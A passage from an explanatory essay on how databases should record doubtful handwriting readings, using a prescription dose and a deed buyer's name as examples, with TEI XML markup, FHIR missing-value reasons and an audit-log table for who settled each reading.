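Many databases would store all of these as a blank, except perhaps the third, where someone would have to choose. This is dangerous for an allergy box. If a nurse wrote "penicillin" and nobody could read it, a blank suggests that the patient has no known allergies, or that nobody asked. The word "illegible" would make a doctor ask the patient again.

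Blanks can also distort research. Suppose nurses write less legibly when a ward is busy, and the ward is busiest when patients are sickest. A disproportionate share of the illegible blood pressure readings will then come from very ill patients, and an analysis that leaves out those readings will make the group look healthier than it was. A researcher who can see which values were illegible can at least test for this.

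FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records, lets a system send a reason for a missing value. Its standard reasons include "unknown" and "not asked" but not illegible handwriting, so a hospital that wants to pass on that detail has to put it somewhere else, such as a note.

### Encoding a doubtful dose and a doubtful name

Editors of historical documents have had a notation for doubt for decades. The Text Encoding Initiative (TEI), a consortium of scholars and institutions, maintains guidelines for marking up texts in XML, which labels pieces of text with tags in angle brackets. A "gap" element marks where the transcriber left something out, for example because it was illegible. An "unclear" element contains text that the transcriber could read, but not with certainty. Its "cert" attribute gives the degree of certainty in words (high, medium, low or unknown) or as a number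 from 0 to 1.

Take the faint "0.5" from the three-slice example. Before anyone has settled the dose, it could look like this, with the machine's probabilities for its two best readings:

```xml
<measure facs="#rx41-dose">
  <choice>
    <unclear cert="0.56" resp="#reader">05</unclear>
    <unclear cert="0.38" resp="#reader">0.5</unclear>
  </choice> mg
</measure>
```

The "choice" element groups competing readings of the same handwriting. The "facs" attribute links the dose to its place in the scanned image, and "resp" identifies who or what is responsible for each reading. The two probabilities add up to 0.94 because the machine assigned the remaining 0.06 to other readings. The second candidate is the correct reading in this example, and keeping it takes a few bytes.

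The buyer's name in a deed can have readings from different sources. Suppose the machine reads "Harmon" with a score of 0.97, but a clerk who knows the county's old families thinks it is "Harmen":

```xml
<persName facs="#deed1908-buyer">J.
  <choice>
    <unclear cert="0.97" resp="#reader">Harmon</unclear>
    <unclear cert="medium" resp="#clerk2">Harmen</unclear>
  </choice>
</persName>
```

The "resp" attribute matters because certainty values from different sources aren't on the same scale. The machine's 0.97 for "Harmon" may partly reflect how common that name is, and nobody has calibrated it against the clerk's "medium". A program that took the reading with the highest number would still choose "Harmon".

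The registry could mark only the doubtful letter, since both readings share the other five. That would be more exact, but it would make the name harder to search for, because an index needs whole names.

TEI was designed for scholarly texts, and few hospitals would use it in a pharmacy system. An ordinary database can store the same information with a few extra columns for the reading's status, alternative readings and location in the image, plus a separate table for its history.

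### Recording who settled the reading

Eventually someone usually settles a doubtful dose. The history should include the evidence they used as well as their name, because looking harder at the ink and phoning the doctor are very different grounds for the same answer. For the invented prescription, it might look like this:

| Time | Who | Action | Dose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | Reader, version 3.2 | Proposed | 05 mg | Image, score 0.56 |
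| 09:20 | Checker A | Left unresolved | None | Image, possible decimal point |
| 09:41 | Pharmacist B | Confirmed | 0.5 mg | Phone call to the doctor |

The log's last row alone would meet the basic need to know who entered the dose. The first two rows help the pharmacy find other errors. If it later discovers that version 3.2 tends to miss faint decimal points, it can search for every dose that this version read and that someone confirmed from the image alone. Without those rows, it would have to recheck every dose from that period to find the same errors.

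The log also needs to show whether a checker confirmed a reading or never opened it. Some software marks a whole page as checked when the user clicks "next". The log then names that user as the checker of every field on the page, including fields nobody looked at.

### What a single clean value loses

Suppose a registry has 10,000 buyers' names, and its clerks can't decide between two readings for 300 of them. If the registry stores one reading for each and picks the right one 70 percent of the time, 90 deeds won't be indexed under the buyer's true name. If it lists both readings, the index grows by 3 percent, and some searchers will find an irrelevant deed and have to check the image, which takes perhaps a minute.

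The loss gets worse when other systems copy the value. A hospital may send the dose to a GP, an insurer and a research database. Once "5 mg" has reached all three without any sign of doubt, a later checker could easily take the matching records as confirmation, although they all come from the same faint ink.

There are still good reasons to record a single value. A nurse can't give a patient "0.5 or 5 mg", and a court has to decide who bought lot 17. Software that checks doses or adds up totals needs one number. A program that isn't built to handle two readings may reject the record or use the first one without warning. Averaging the readings would make no sense, because it would give a dose that no doctor wrote.

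A hospital that keeps every score and alternative for every field will have thousands of readings labeled "doubtful" that a checker settled in two seconds, and staff will learn to ignore the label. Some hospital lawyers would also worry about a record showing that the machine's reading of a dose had a score of 0.62 if the patient was harmed. That worry is a reason to act on low scores, though I wouldn't expect every institution to agree.

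These objections are mostly about what people should act on, and they don't justify deleting the history. A record can show one working value for everyday use and still keep the other readings, the image and the log. It can carry a visible label only where the doubt is unresolved. On an old deed, the label may be permanent, because everyone who could have confirmed J. Harmon's real name has died.

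A dose needs a stricter rule. While it is unresolved, the working value should be recorded as missing, with a label for staff to contact the doctor, so that no one can dispense the machine's best guess by accident. If nobody can reach the doctor and the patient can't wait, a pharmacist or another doctor may have to decide what is safe to give. Staff should then record that decision as a new clinical judgement and leave the original reading unresolved.
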